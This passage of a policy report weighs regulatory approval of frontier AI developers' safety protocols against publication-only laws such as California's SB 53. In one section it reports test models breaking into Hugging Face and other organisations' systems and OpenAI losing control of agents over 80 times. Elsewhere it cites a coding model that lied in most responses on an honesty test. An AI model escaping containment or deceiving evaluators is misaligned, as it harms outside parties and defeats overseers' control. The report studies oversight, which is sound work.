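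| Task | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Judging protocol revisions | 5 developers × 1 revision × 30 days = 150 days (1 assessor) | 12 developers × 3.5 revisions × 145 days = 6,090 days (30 assessors) |
| Judging a safety case for every release | 5 developers × 4 releases × 30 days = 600 days (3 assessors) | 12 developers × 6 releases × 145 days = 10,440 days (52 assessors) |
| Testing every release | 5 developers × 4 releases × 210 days = 4,200 days (21 assessors) | 12 developers × 6 releases × 210 days = 15,120 days (76 assessors) |
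| All three | 4,950 days (25 assessors) | 31,650 days (158 assessors) |

AISI could employ roughly 200 people if it spent half of its £60 million annual budget on staff who cost £150,000 each. Doing all three tasks would take between an eighth and four-fifths of them. At the upper end, AISI would have little time left for the research that makes its judgements valuable. Judging protocols alone would take at most 30 people, or 15 per cent.

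US capacity is harder to judge. The June order directs officials to hire more cybersecurity specialists, but it relies on money Congress has already provided. An early draft of the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, somewhat more than AISI gets, but the bill as introduced left this out.

A shortage of assessors is therefore a good argument against having the government test and license every model, but a much weaker one against having it approve protocols. The argument's strength against selective testing, modelled on nuclear inspectors' hold points, would be somewhere in between.

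The average workload does not reflect two difficulties. First, work would arrive unevenly, starting with every developer's first protocol at once. At the high rate of release, about six models would also be in testing on a typical day, and more when rivals hurried to launch together. Second, assessors are not interchangeable. A regulator with thirty excellent hackers and no biologist could not judge whether a test for biological weapons risks was hard enough. It might need only two or three biologists, but every developer would also like to hire them.

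## How good developers' protocols are, and how well they are kept, without approval

Thirty assessors would be worth hiring only if they found something to correct. Outside researchers have graded developers' protocols, and since January 2026 California law has required the largest developers to follow theirs. There is now some evidence about how developers behave when nobody has to approve their protocols.

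### What the graders found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the protocols of twelve companies that had promised at the Seoul summit to publish one. The researchers, from the safety organisation SaferAI, based 65 criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave each company between 0 and 100 per cent on each. The criteria include whether the company states how much risk it will accept and whether it has an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

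These scores look worse than they are because the researchers deliberately used a standard that other industries took decades to reach. Comparing the companies with one another is more useful. A company that copied the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

An approver could therefore ask for a lot without waiting for new science, especially about how companies organise themselves. A company that copied the best governance provisions would score 75 per cent on governance, where the median was 20. Only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in any detail, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Copying would help less with risk analysis, where it would bring a company's score to only 39 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often relied on words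 such as "severe" with no way to measure them, and an official would also struggle to supply the missing numbers.

The scores measure how much a company has committed to in writing, which is only loosely related to adequacy. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a protocol described a process, not whether the process would work, so a company could score well for promising a filter test even if the test was weak. They also ignored everything outside the protocol, so a careful company that wrote little down would score badly. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind in their ranking, but on the website AI Lab Watch, where scores also reflect other evidence, Google DeepMind got 20 per cent and Meta 5. SaferAI had also helped to write the protocol of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

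Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence collected up to 3 June. The institute campaigns for stronger regulation. Its panel still ranked five leading developers in nearly the same order as SaferAI had, even though several of the five had revised their protocols between the two assessments.

| Developer | SaferAI's overall score, 2025 | Expert panel's grade for safety frameworks, July 2026 |
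|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The institute reports that all five published fuller protocols as American and European legal deadlines approached. This is some evidence that a duty to publish improves protocols even if nobody approves them. But some of the new versions still lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions. Voluntary promises did less, as six companies that had promised protocols at Seoul, including the French developer Mistral, had not published one when Stelling and colleagues did their grading.

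### How protocols changed in 2025 and 2026

The most important change was at Anthropic, whose protocol many other companies had used as a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment.

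In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by GovAI, Williams and Freund describe other commitments that Anthropic loosened. Anthropic had committed to security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing model weights, but now recommends it for the whole industry instead. It also dropped its promise that, once a model could do the work of a junior AI researcher, it would make a formal case that the risks were acceptable. It kept all the safeguards it already had.

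Anthropic argued that if it slowed down alone, less careful rivals would take the lead. It also thought the old policy discouraged the company from admitting that a model was dangerous, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. In his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that some old requirements had distorted the company's safety work.

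Williams and Freund came to accept most of this reasoning. The old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was pulling ahead without similar ones. They preferred an honest statement to a promise the company would not keep. But Anthropic's argument is a better case for approval than for publication. If no company can be much stricter than its rivals without falling behind, somebody has to hold all of them to a common minimum, but SB 53 lets each company set its own minimum.

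The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, and that some companies made their promises conditional on what competitors do. xAI published a draft protocol with specific capability thresholds but removed them from the final version in August 2025. xAI's Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's hacking thresholds, according to Stelling and colleagues.

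Companies also strengthened their protocols, mostly by covering more risks and disclosing more. Google DeepMind added sections on manipulation, models with aims of their own, and internal use. Meta explained in more detail how it identifies threats. Anthropic promised to publish a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some used only internally. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of its directors, the power to request outside reviews of these reports. Anthropic keeps a public log of such changes. Companies mainly loosened the promises that might have stopped a release, which are the ones an approver would have most reason to defend.

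Dropping the pause commitment probably had no legal consequences in California. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic says this framework is its document for complying with the law and that the older policy is voluntary. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, considers the compliance framework much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. Stelling and colleagues graded the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive, so its score of 34 per cent probably overstates what California can make the company do.

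### What a compliance review checks

A compliance review checks whether a company has kept to its protocol. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) explains how an outsider could carry one out. The reviewer might turn each promise into a list of things to check, such as how long a filter test lasted and whether the testers had the right experience. The reviewer would then look for evidence in internal reports and staff interviews, and a thorough reviewer would also examine the company's monitoring systems and code.

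Homewood and colleagues suggest a yearly review by a large accounting firm, perhaps with help from specialists who evaluate AI models. They cite research in other fields suggesting that people perform better when they expect an audit. They also warn that reviewers can be a security risk. An insider at Amazon Web Services found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access customer data from the bank Capital One.

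By May 2025 only Anthropic and G42 had committed to outside compliance reviews. Anthropic's review is annual and covers its main procedural commitments, but its log of developments up to May 2026 lists no completed review. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had founded a non-profit, AVERI, to promote outside audits. In a paper the next month, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four levels of audit, with higher levels giving more confidence in the findings. They argued that auditors should examine security, internal use of models and how companies make safety decisions, as well as released products.

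The most detailed public account of a developer's compliance is Anthropic's review of its own first year, published in October 2024. The company had finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and failed to design one set of tests to show the safety margin its policy required. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also changed the policy to require testing every six months instead of every three, arguing that hurried tests were worse. The change may have been sensible, but under an approval regime Anthropic would have had to persuade the regulator to accept it.

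Outsiders have mostly had to compare what companies promise with what they publish. xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its tests, although the company had promised in its protocol to share the results. Its final protocol barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. According to Gallagher, a week later xAI released a coding model that had lied 71.9 per cent of the time, and the company said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

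Google's protocol promises new risk tests when an update makes a model materially better. In February 2026 the company released an update that more than doubled a model's score on a reasoning test, and told the Midas Project that its tests of the earlier model still applied. It later said it had run more safety tests, but did not publish them with the update. An auditor could have checked whether those tests took place, but without one, readers have only Google's statement that they did.

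### The first year of SB 53

In February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog called the Midas Project made the first public complaint under the law. It accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as High risk for cybersecurity, although it wrote in the model's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project argued that a High rating triggered safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model itself.

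OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It said those safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. But it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for the ability (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

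An approver could have helped here without knowing much about AI. Anyone with the power to send the protocol back would have had good reason to ask exactly when the safeguards applied. Under SB 53, nobody had to ask until OpenAI had released the model, and by then the company had a strong interest in the narrower reading.

The Midas Project's second complaint, in September, is harder to answer. In the framework it published in May for SB 53, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk and give it a tier from one to three on each. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI published assessments under its older Preparedness Framework, but The Midas Project says these leave out loss of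 control, one of the four risks. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" of its compliance and that the older framework remained its foundation.

OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, but that would be a partial defence at best, because SB 53 also requires a summary of the risk assessment when a large developer releases a model. The tiers had been in a public document for months, so a regulator's approval of that document would not have prevented the omission. The remedy is enforcement, which SB 53 already allows.

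On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI*). The case concerns the July break-in at Hugging Face. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and kept testing when it had evidence that its containment was too weak. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public material. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

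The title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance and does not mention SB 53. Unfair competition law lets the state sue over business practices that break other laws, so SB 53 could still come into the case. Nuisance law may matter more, because it lets the state argue that OpenAI's testing endangered the public whether or not the company followed its protocol. A court that agreed could order better safeguards. California therefore has a way to challenge inadequate precautions even though SB 53 does not provide one. But the state sued four months after the break-in, and a contested case could last for years.

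### Models that broke into outside systems during tests

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models lasted about two and a half days, according to the Attorney General, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told it days later. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models got into real organisations' systems during tests.

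It is unclear whether OpenAI's protocols covered what happened. The framework it wrote for SB 53 applies to models it has released and only "in some cases" to those it uses internally, when the danger is that a model gets around oversight. An experimental model that escapes from a test might be one of those cases, but a break-in that injures nobody is much less serious than the catastrophes the law addresses.

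The older Preparedness Framework was more clearly relevant because it required safeguards for Critical models during development. Two critics of OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the models in the July incident seemed to have reached that level for cybersecurity. If they are right, OpenAI should have had those safeguards before it continued development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, described the incident and the early evidence that Astra might be Critical as separate developments. The dispute is about whether OpenAI should have recognised the danger sooner, a judgement its protocol left to the company.

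A regulator would plausibly have noticed the general weakness. The Future of Life Institute's panel, using evidence from before the break-in, advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before doing so widely. Stelling and colleagues had already found safeguards against loss of control badly underdeveloped across the industry. A regulator with the same documents could have insisted on rules for isolating and monitoring tests before approving OpenAI's protocol.

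Rules on paper would not have been enough, though. On 4 August a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about earlier warning signs. *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) quotes press reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from several tests at once. A regulator might have learned this by sending an inspector to the company, but not by reading a protocol. Anthropic's incidents also seem to have been failures of practice. In its assessment that September, the company said it had told its models they were in a simulation when a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet.

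An inspector would probably have underestimated the model, as OpenAI did, so the most likely benefit of approval is a requirement to monitor every test, including those that seem harmless. Such monitoring could have shortened the attack even if nobody had predicted it.

OpenAI adopted rules of this kind after the incident. It paused some training for two weeks in August and announced monitoring tools designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the work at once, according to Fortune (2026). In the September incident, OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. Unless staff initially had reason to think the alert was false, the company missed this deadline by more than an hour. Missing the deadline would have been a violation if it had been part of an approved protocol,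 but because it was an internal procedure, OpenAI could miss it without breaching SB 53.

### What outsiders cannot see

OpenAI told Attorney General Bonta that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Only a few of those events are public, so counting the known incidents would have badly underestimated the total. Some may have been trivial, but Bonta complains that OpenAI will not provide the details needed to tell. Other companies may have similar records that nobody has asked for.

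The complaints about broken protocols are similarly incomplete evidence. Most come from one watchdog that reads public documents, which can show that a risk tier is missing but not that a week-long test stopped after two days. The complaints are also mainly about companies that have made specific promises, so Mistral, which has not published a protocol, attracts fewer of them than OpenAI does.

There is even less evidence on whether protocols prevent catastrophes. If the chance of a catastrophe had been 10 per cent in each of the three years after Anthropic published the first protocol, there would still have been a 73 per cent chance of no catastrophe in that time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Several years without a catastrophe are therefore compatible with dangerously weak protocols, whether or not a regulator has approved them. No frontier developer has yet worked under an approval regime, so there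 is no record of one to compare.

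## What approval costs, and how it changes the rules developers write

Without an approval regime to study, a simple model can at least show which of the unknowns about its costs and benefits matter most.

### An illustrative model

Suppose that a share q of protocols is inadequate. If a regulator has to approve protocols, developers correct a share d of the inadequate ones. If developers only have to publish their protocols, public scrutiny leads them to correct a smaller share, s. Each uncorrected inadequate protocol has an expected loss L, the chance that it leads to a catastrophe multiplied by the damage. Approval therefore prevents q(d − s)L more expected loss per protocol than publication does.

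Against this, the regulator wrongly rejects a share f of the adequate protocols, and each mistake costs R, mostly through delay. Review costs C per protocol. Approval is worth having when:

q(d − s)L > f(1 − q)R + C

In a hypothetical case, 30 per cent of protocols are inadequate. Approval corrects 60 per cent of these, while public scrutiny corrects 20 per cent. If an inadequate protocol that goes uncorrected causes a loss of L, approval reduces the expected loss per protocol by 0.3 × 0.4 × L, or 0.12L, compared with public scrutiny. Each review costs $2 million, and the regulator wrongly rejects 10 per cent of adequate protocols at a cost of $10 million each. The expected cost of approval per protocol is therefore 0.1 × 0.7 × $10 million + $2 million, or $2.7 million. Approval is better if L is more than $22.5 million.

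That is equivalent to a 2.25 per cent chance of a $1 billion disaster, or about a 1 in 4,400 chance of a $100 billion disaster. People's estimates of AI risk differ by much more than this, so two people could agree on every other number and still disagree about approval.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Break-even L |
|---|---|
| None | $22.5 million |
| Half of protocols are inadequate | $12.5 million |
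| A tenth of protocols are inadequate | $72.5 million |
| A wrongful rejection costs $100 million | $75 million |
| Approval corrects 25 per cent of inadequate protocols | $180 million |
| Approval corrects 21 per cent of inadequate protocols | $900 million |

The result depends most on how much better the regulator is than the public. If the regulator is no better, approval wastes money no matter how dangerous AI is.

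The costs could easily be higher than $10 million and $2 million. The restrictions that took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline in June 2026 lasted 19 days, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. A company with $10 billion in annual sales that lost a tenth of its sales for 19 days would lose $52 million, which raises the break-even L to $47 million. As for review, *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out that the main cost of approving drugs is the testing firms must do beforehand, and that the agency's decision costs much less. A regulator that requires a month-long filter test imposes a similar cost.

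A regulator might catch fewer than 60 per cent of inadequate protocols. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug regulators know where to look for most dangers, such as liver damage, and can see that a trial is taking place. An AI developer, by contrast, can run a test several times in private and submit the best result. *Certified Safe* (2024), which favours approval for frontier AI, warns that applicants might also report their data fraudulently. Requiring developers to register important tests in advance would help with selective reporting, and inspections would help with fraud.

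Public scrutiny has weaknesses too. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) argues that disclosure achieves little without performance standards and enforcement, and notes that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash. The crash shows that disclosure can fail, though it might have been worse without disclosure.

There is better evidence on whether outsiders can see what developers change. *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of seven companies' protocols. Where a company had published an account of its revisions, the account did not make clear what had changed, and in which direction, for 64 per cent of the material changes, and it gave no hint of 30 per cent. Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. The exact percentages are uncertain because Zhu relied on AI models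 for much of the classification and no second person checked it independently.

Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list every material change to a protocol and say whether each one strengthens or weakens it. This would cost very little. If the requirement raised the share of inadequate protocols that public scrutiny corrects from 20 to 40 per cent, the break-even L would double to $45 million. Supporters of approval therefore have to show that it beats a well-designed publication law, which would be harder than showing that it beats the present laws.

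### What the model leaves out

The most serious omission is false reassurance. In the example, 12 per cent of all protocols are inadequate but still win approval. These mistaken approvals will do more damage if outside researchers stop looking for faults in approved protocols, or if customers take fewer precautions. If they do 50 per cent more damage, the break-even L doubles to $45 million. If they do twice as much damage, approval prevents no loss, even though the regulator is three times as good as the public at correcting bad protocols. A regulator could reduce this danger by publishing what it checked and what it could not.

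The break-even calculation omits a possible benefit of approval, which is that developers may write better protocols because they expect a regulator to read them. Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug companies test more than they otherwise would because the regulator's standard is higher than their own would be, and because they want to stay on good terms with an agency that will judge their future products. If approval reduced the share of inadequate drafts from 30 to 20 per cent, the break-even L would fall to $17.5 million.

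The model also treats approval as one decision, although a regulator can learn more later. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities that are costly to undo and whose harm becomes clear only after they start. They find that a regulator should sometimes commit not to reopen its decision. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a regulator that can begin with a restricted trial, then use what it learns to decide whether to release the system fully or withdraw it. An AI regulator might similarly approve a new kind of filter test for six months and a limited group of customers, although this would not work for an AI model with published weights.

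### Why developers gain by promising little

Suppose two developers each test their filters for a month on nine models out of ten, and cut the tenth test short to meet a launch date. One promised month-long tests in its protocol, and the other promised "appropriate testing". Only the first has broken its protocol, even though they did the same thing. A law that punishes developers for breaking their protocols gives them a reason to use vaguer wording.

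Vague protocols are as much a problem under publication laws as under approval, and probably more, because those laws let nobody send a vague protocol back. Audits don't solve the problem. Homewood and colleagues warn that compliance reviews can become "box-ticking exercises" when commitments are so vague that almost any behaviour satisfies them.

It is unclear how strong the incentive is in practice, and there is some pressure in the other direction. Stelling and colleagues note that public grading may encourage companies to make strong promises for the sake of their reputation.

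Zhu found that 75 per cent of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The share fell from 78 per cent before SB 53 took effect to 72 per cent afterwards, so there is no sign that the law made companies back away from their commitments faster. Companies also added 173 new commitments, so the protocols did not necessarily become weaker overall.

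Some changes look very much like companies promising less. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly by the example of AI progress becoming twice as fast as in 2020–2024. It replaced this with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which would make it much harder to prove that the company had crossed the threshold. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its protocol every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, saying this aligned the schedule with its regulatory obligations. SB 53 and the EU code both require a yearly review, so the legal minimum seems to have led Microsoft to weaken its promise.

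A minimum standard set by the regulator would solve part of the problem. If the regulator required month-long filter tests and rejected phrases like "appropriate testing", both developers in the example would have to make the same promise. Braithwaite suggested punishing companies more severely for having no rules than for breaking them, which would stop a company from avoiding liability by writing nothing. SB 53 sets the same maximum penalty for both violations.

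But a minimum gives developers no reason to promise more. A developer that could easily test for six weeks would still promise only the required month. The regulator could demand six weeks from that developer, as Braithwaite's tailored rules would allow, but then developers would have a reason to hide what they could do. Letting each protocol contain both binding rules and separate targets might work better, if developers could miss a target without penalty as long as they reported it. The developer could then publish a target of six weeks while being legally required to test for only a month.

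### Approving rules that change every few weeks

Anthropic published five versions of its main protocol between 24 February and 8 July 2026, an average of one every five weeks. It also revised its separate compliance framework, which a regulator would be more likely to judge, three times in the seven months to late July. S. 5616 set a limit of 90 days for reviewing a model. If a regulator had taken that long to review each version of the main protocol, it would have finished with the 2 April version on 1 July, when Anthropic had already published two newer ones.

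Licensing every model would be worse. Ball observes that developers already adjust their models almost weekly, and argues for regulating the company instead.

Public participation could add to the delay. Braithwaite cites figures from 1973, when the US Atomic Energy Commission took an average of six months to approve construction of a nuclear plant if only the applicant took part, but 29 months if an outside party had full rights to intervene. People probably intervened more often in difficult cases, so participation may not explain the whole difference. Still, a regulator that wanted outsiders' help with every amendment would need to set a short deadline for written comments.

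A delay in approving an amendment does less harm than a delay in approving a developer's first protocol, because the developer can keep working under the version already in force. It does more harm when the old rules do not suit a new model or when they require a test that researchers have shown to be useless. There are three main ways to reduce the delay.

Under deemed approval, an amendment takes effect if the regulator does not answer by a deadline. This limits delay, but a busy regulator could approve a weaker test without reading it. The law could instead treat silence as approval only for changes that do not loosen a safeguard.

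A fast track would let officials read only what had changed. Zhu compared two versions of Anthropic's protocol from that spring and counted 61 commitments and five material changes. An official with a marked-up copy might judge five changes in a few days.

Interim effect would let a developer follow an amendment while the regulator considers it. American drug companies can already do this when they strengthen the warning on a label. This suits amendments that make rules stricter, but fewer amendments do that than one might hope. Four of Anthropic's five changes weakened a commitment. About 18 per cent of the material changes to existing commitments in Zhu's whole sample made a commitment stricter in one way and weaker in another, such as by making a test longer but applying it to fewer models.

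These remedies work best together. A developer could adopt stricter rules immediately. Looser or mixed changes would go onto the fast track, and the old rule would stay in force until the regulator answered. The developer would have to classify each change itself and would face a penalty for deliberately describing a looser rule as stricter.

### Lawsuits after approval

Critics worry that a developer whose approved protocol fails will escape liability by blaming the regulator. American law on medical products shows that this depends on how the legislature writes the statute. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 that the FDA's approval of a medical device protected its manufacturer from claims under state law. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it ruled 6 to 3 that the FDA's approval of a drug and its label did not protect the drug's manufacturer. Congress had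 written a clause overriding state requirements for devices, but not for drugs.

The Court in *Wyeth* also relied on the rule about warning labels, which let the company strengthen its warning without waiting for the FDA. The company therefore could not blame the agency for the weak warning. If an AI law let developers adopt stricter tests immediately, a developer that kept using a week-long test would similarly struggle to blame the regulator.

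Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, use a mathematical model to study when approval should protect a firm from lawsuits. They conclude that it should do so only when a product brings large benefits to people other than the firm, because the threat of lawsuits might then discourage the firm from developing it. They think this roughly fits existing practice, in which drug companies face strict trials but are rarely held liable, while aircraft makers face more lenient certification and a serious threat of lawsuits.

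Frontier AI might well bring large benefits to others, for example by speeding up medical research, so their argument could support some protection. But the argument is theoretical, and protection would further weaken the incentives of a company that could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe. Legislators who want approval to add to the pressure on developers should state that approval is not a defence. Even then, a jury might treat an approved protocol as evidence that the company took care.

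### Effects on competition

Regulation can help established companies by keeping newcomers out. Coglianese and Kagan give the examples of professional licensing and rules that treat existing firms more favourably than new ones. They also cite evidence that this does not always happen. The United States deregulated several major industries in the 1970s and 1980s, which would have been unlikely if the established firms had controlled policy.

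Protocol approval would put newcomers at some disadvantage. A $2 million review costs a company with $500 million in annual revenue 0.4 per cent of that revenue, but a company with $10 billion only 0.02 per cent. Delay also hurts a company with one product more than a company with several. Carpenter and Ezell note that a good reputation with the regulator can make approval quicker and more likely, so a newcomer would lack an advantage that its rivals had built up over years.

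A size threshold removes much of this disadvantage. If approval applied only to companies above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, a start-up would need no approval until it was large. But the threshold would leave some dangerous models unregulated, because small companies can train them too.

Secrecy may favour established developers more than cost does. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) argued that the White House's unpublished framework for testing models helped the big companies whose staff had read it in a preview that largely excluded open-source developers. A regulator that published its standards and its reasons for approving each protocol would give newcomers something to copy. Developers might object to revealing their methods, but SB 53 already requires them to publish their protocols with sensitive details removed.

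### Regulators' independence

A regulator that deals with the same few companies every month may start to see problems as the companies do. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let manufacturers test and certify many parts of their own aircraft since 2005. It approved the Boeing 737 MAX after tests lasting less than two years. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and congressional investigators later criticised how much the FAA had left to Boeing. An AI regulator with too few experts would also be tempted to rely on developers' staff.

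But companies influence other kinds of regulation too. Braithwaite quotes a former head of an American drug industry association, who said that his group had commented on 60 proposed regulations in three or four years. He said that at least a third never appeared in final form, and that every one included a significant part of the group's suggestions. Publication laws are vulnerable too, since the frontier AI laws in California and New York both became weaker while companies were lobbying. The specific danger in approval is that an official who becomes too friendly with one developer can accept a weak test without anyone outside noticing. Publishing the reasons for approvals would make this harder, as would having a second team review a sample of them.

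Politicians can also threaten a regulator's independence. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (November 2026) described staff at a Commerce Department centre, apparently CAISI under a new name, reporting informally to a White House office. If the centre approved protocols, a developer might reasonably wonder whether its approval depended on its filter test or on its relations with the president.

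The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that giving any agency power over releases will lead to political favouritism and capture by industry. But it considers the informal American practice worse than formal licensing, because the government need not publish its reasons and companies have no clear way to appeal. The United States already has some of the problems that critics associate with approval.
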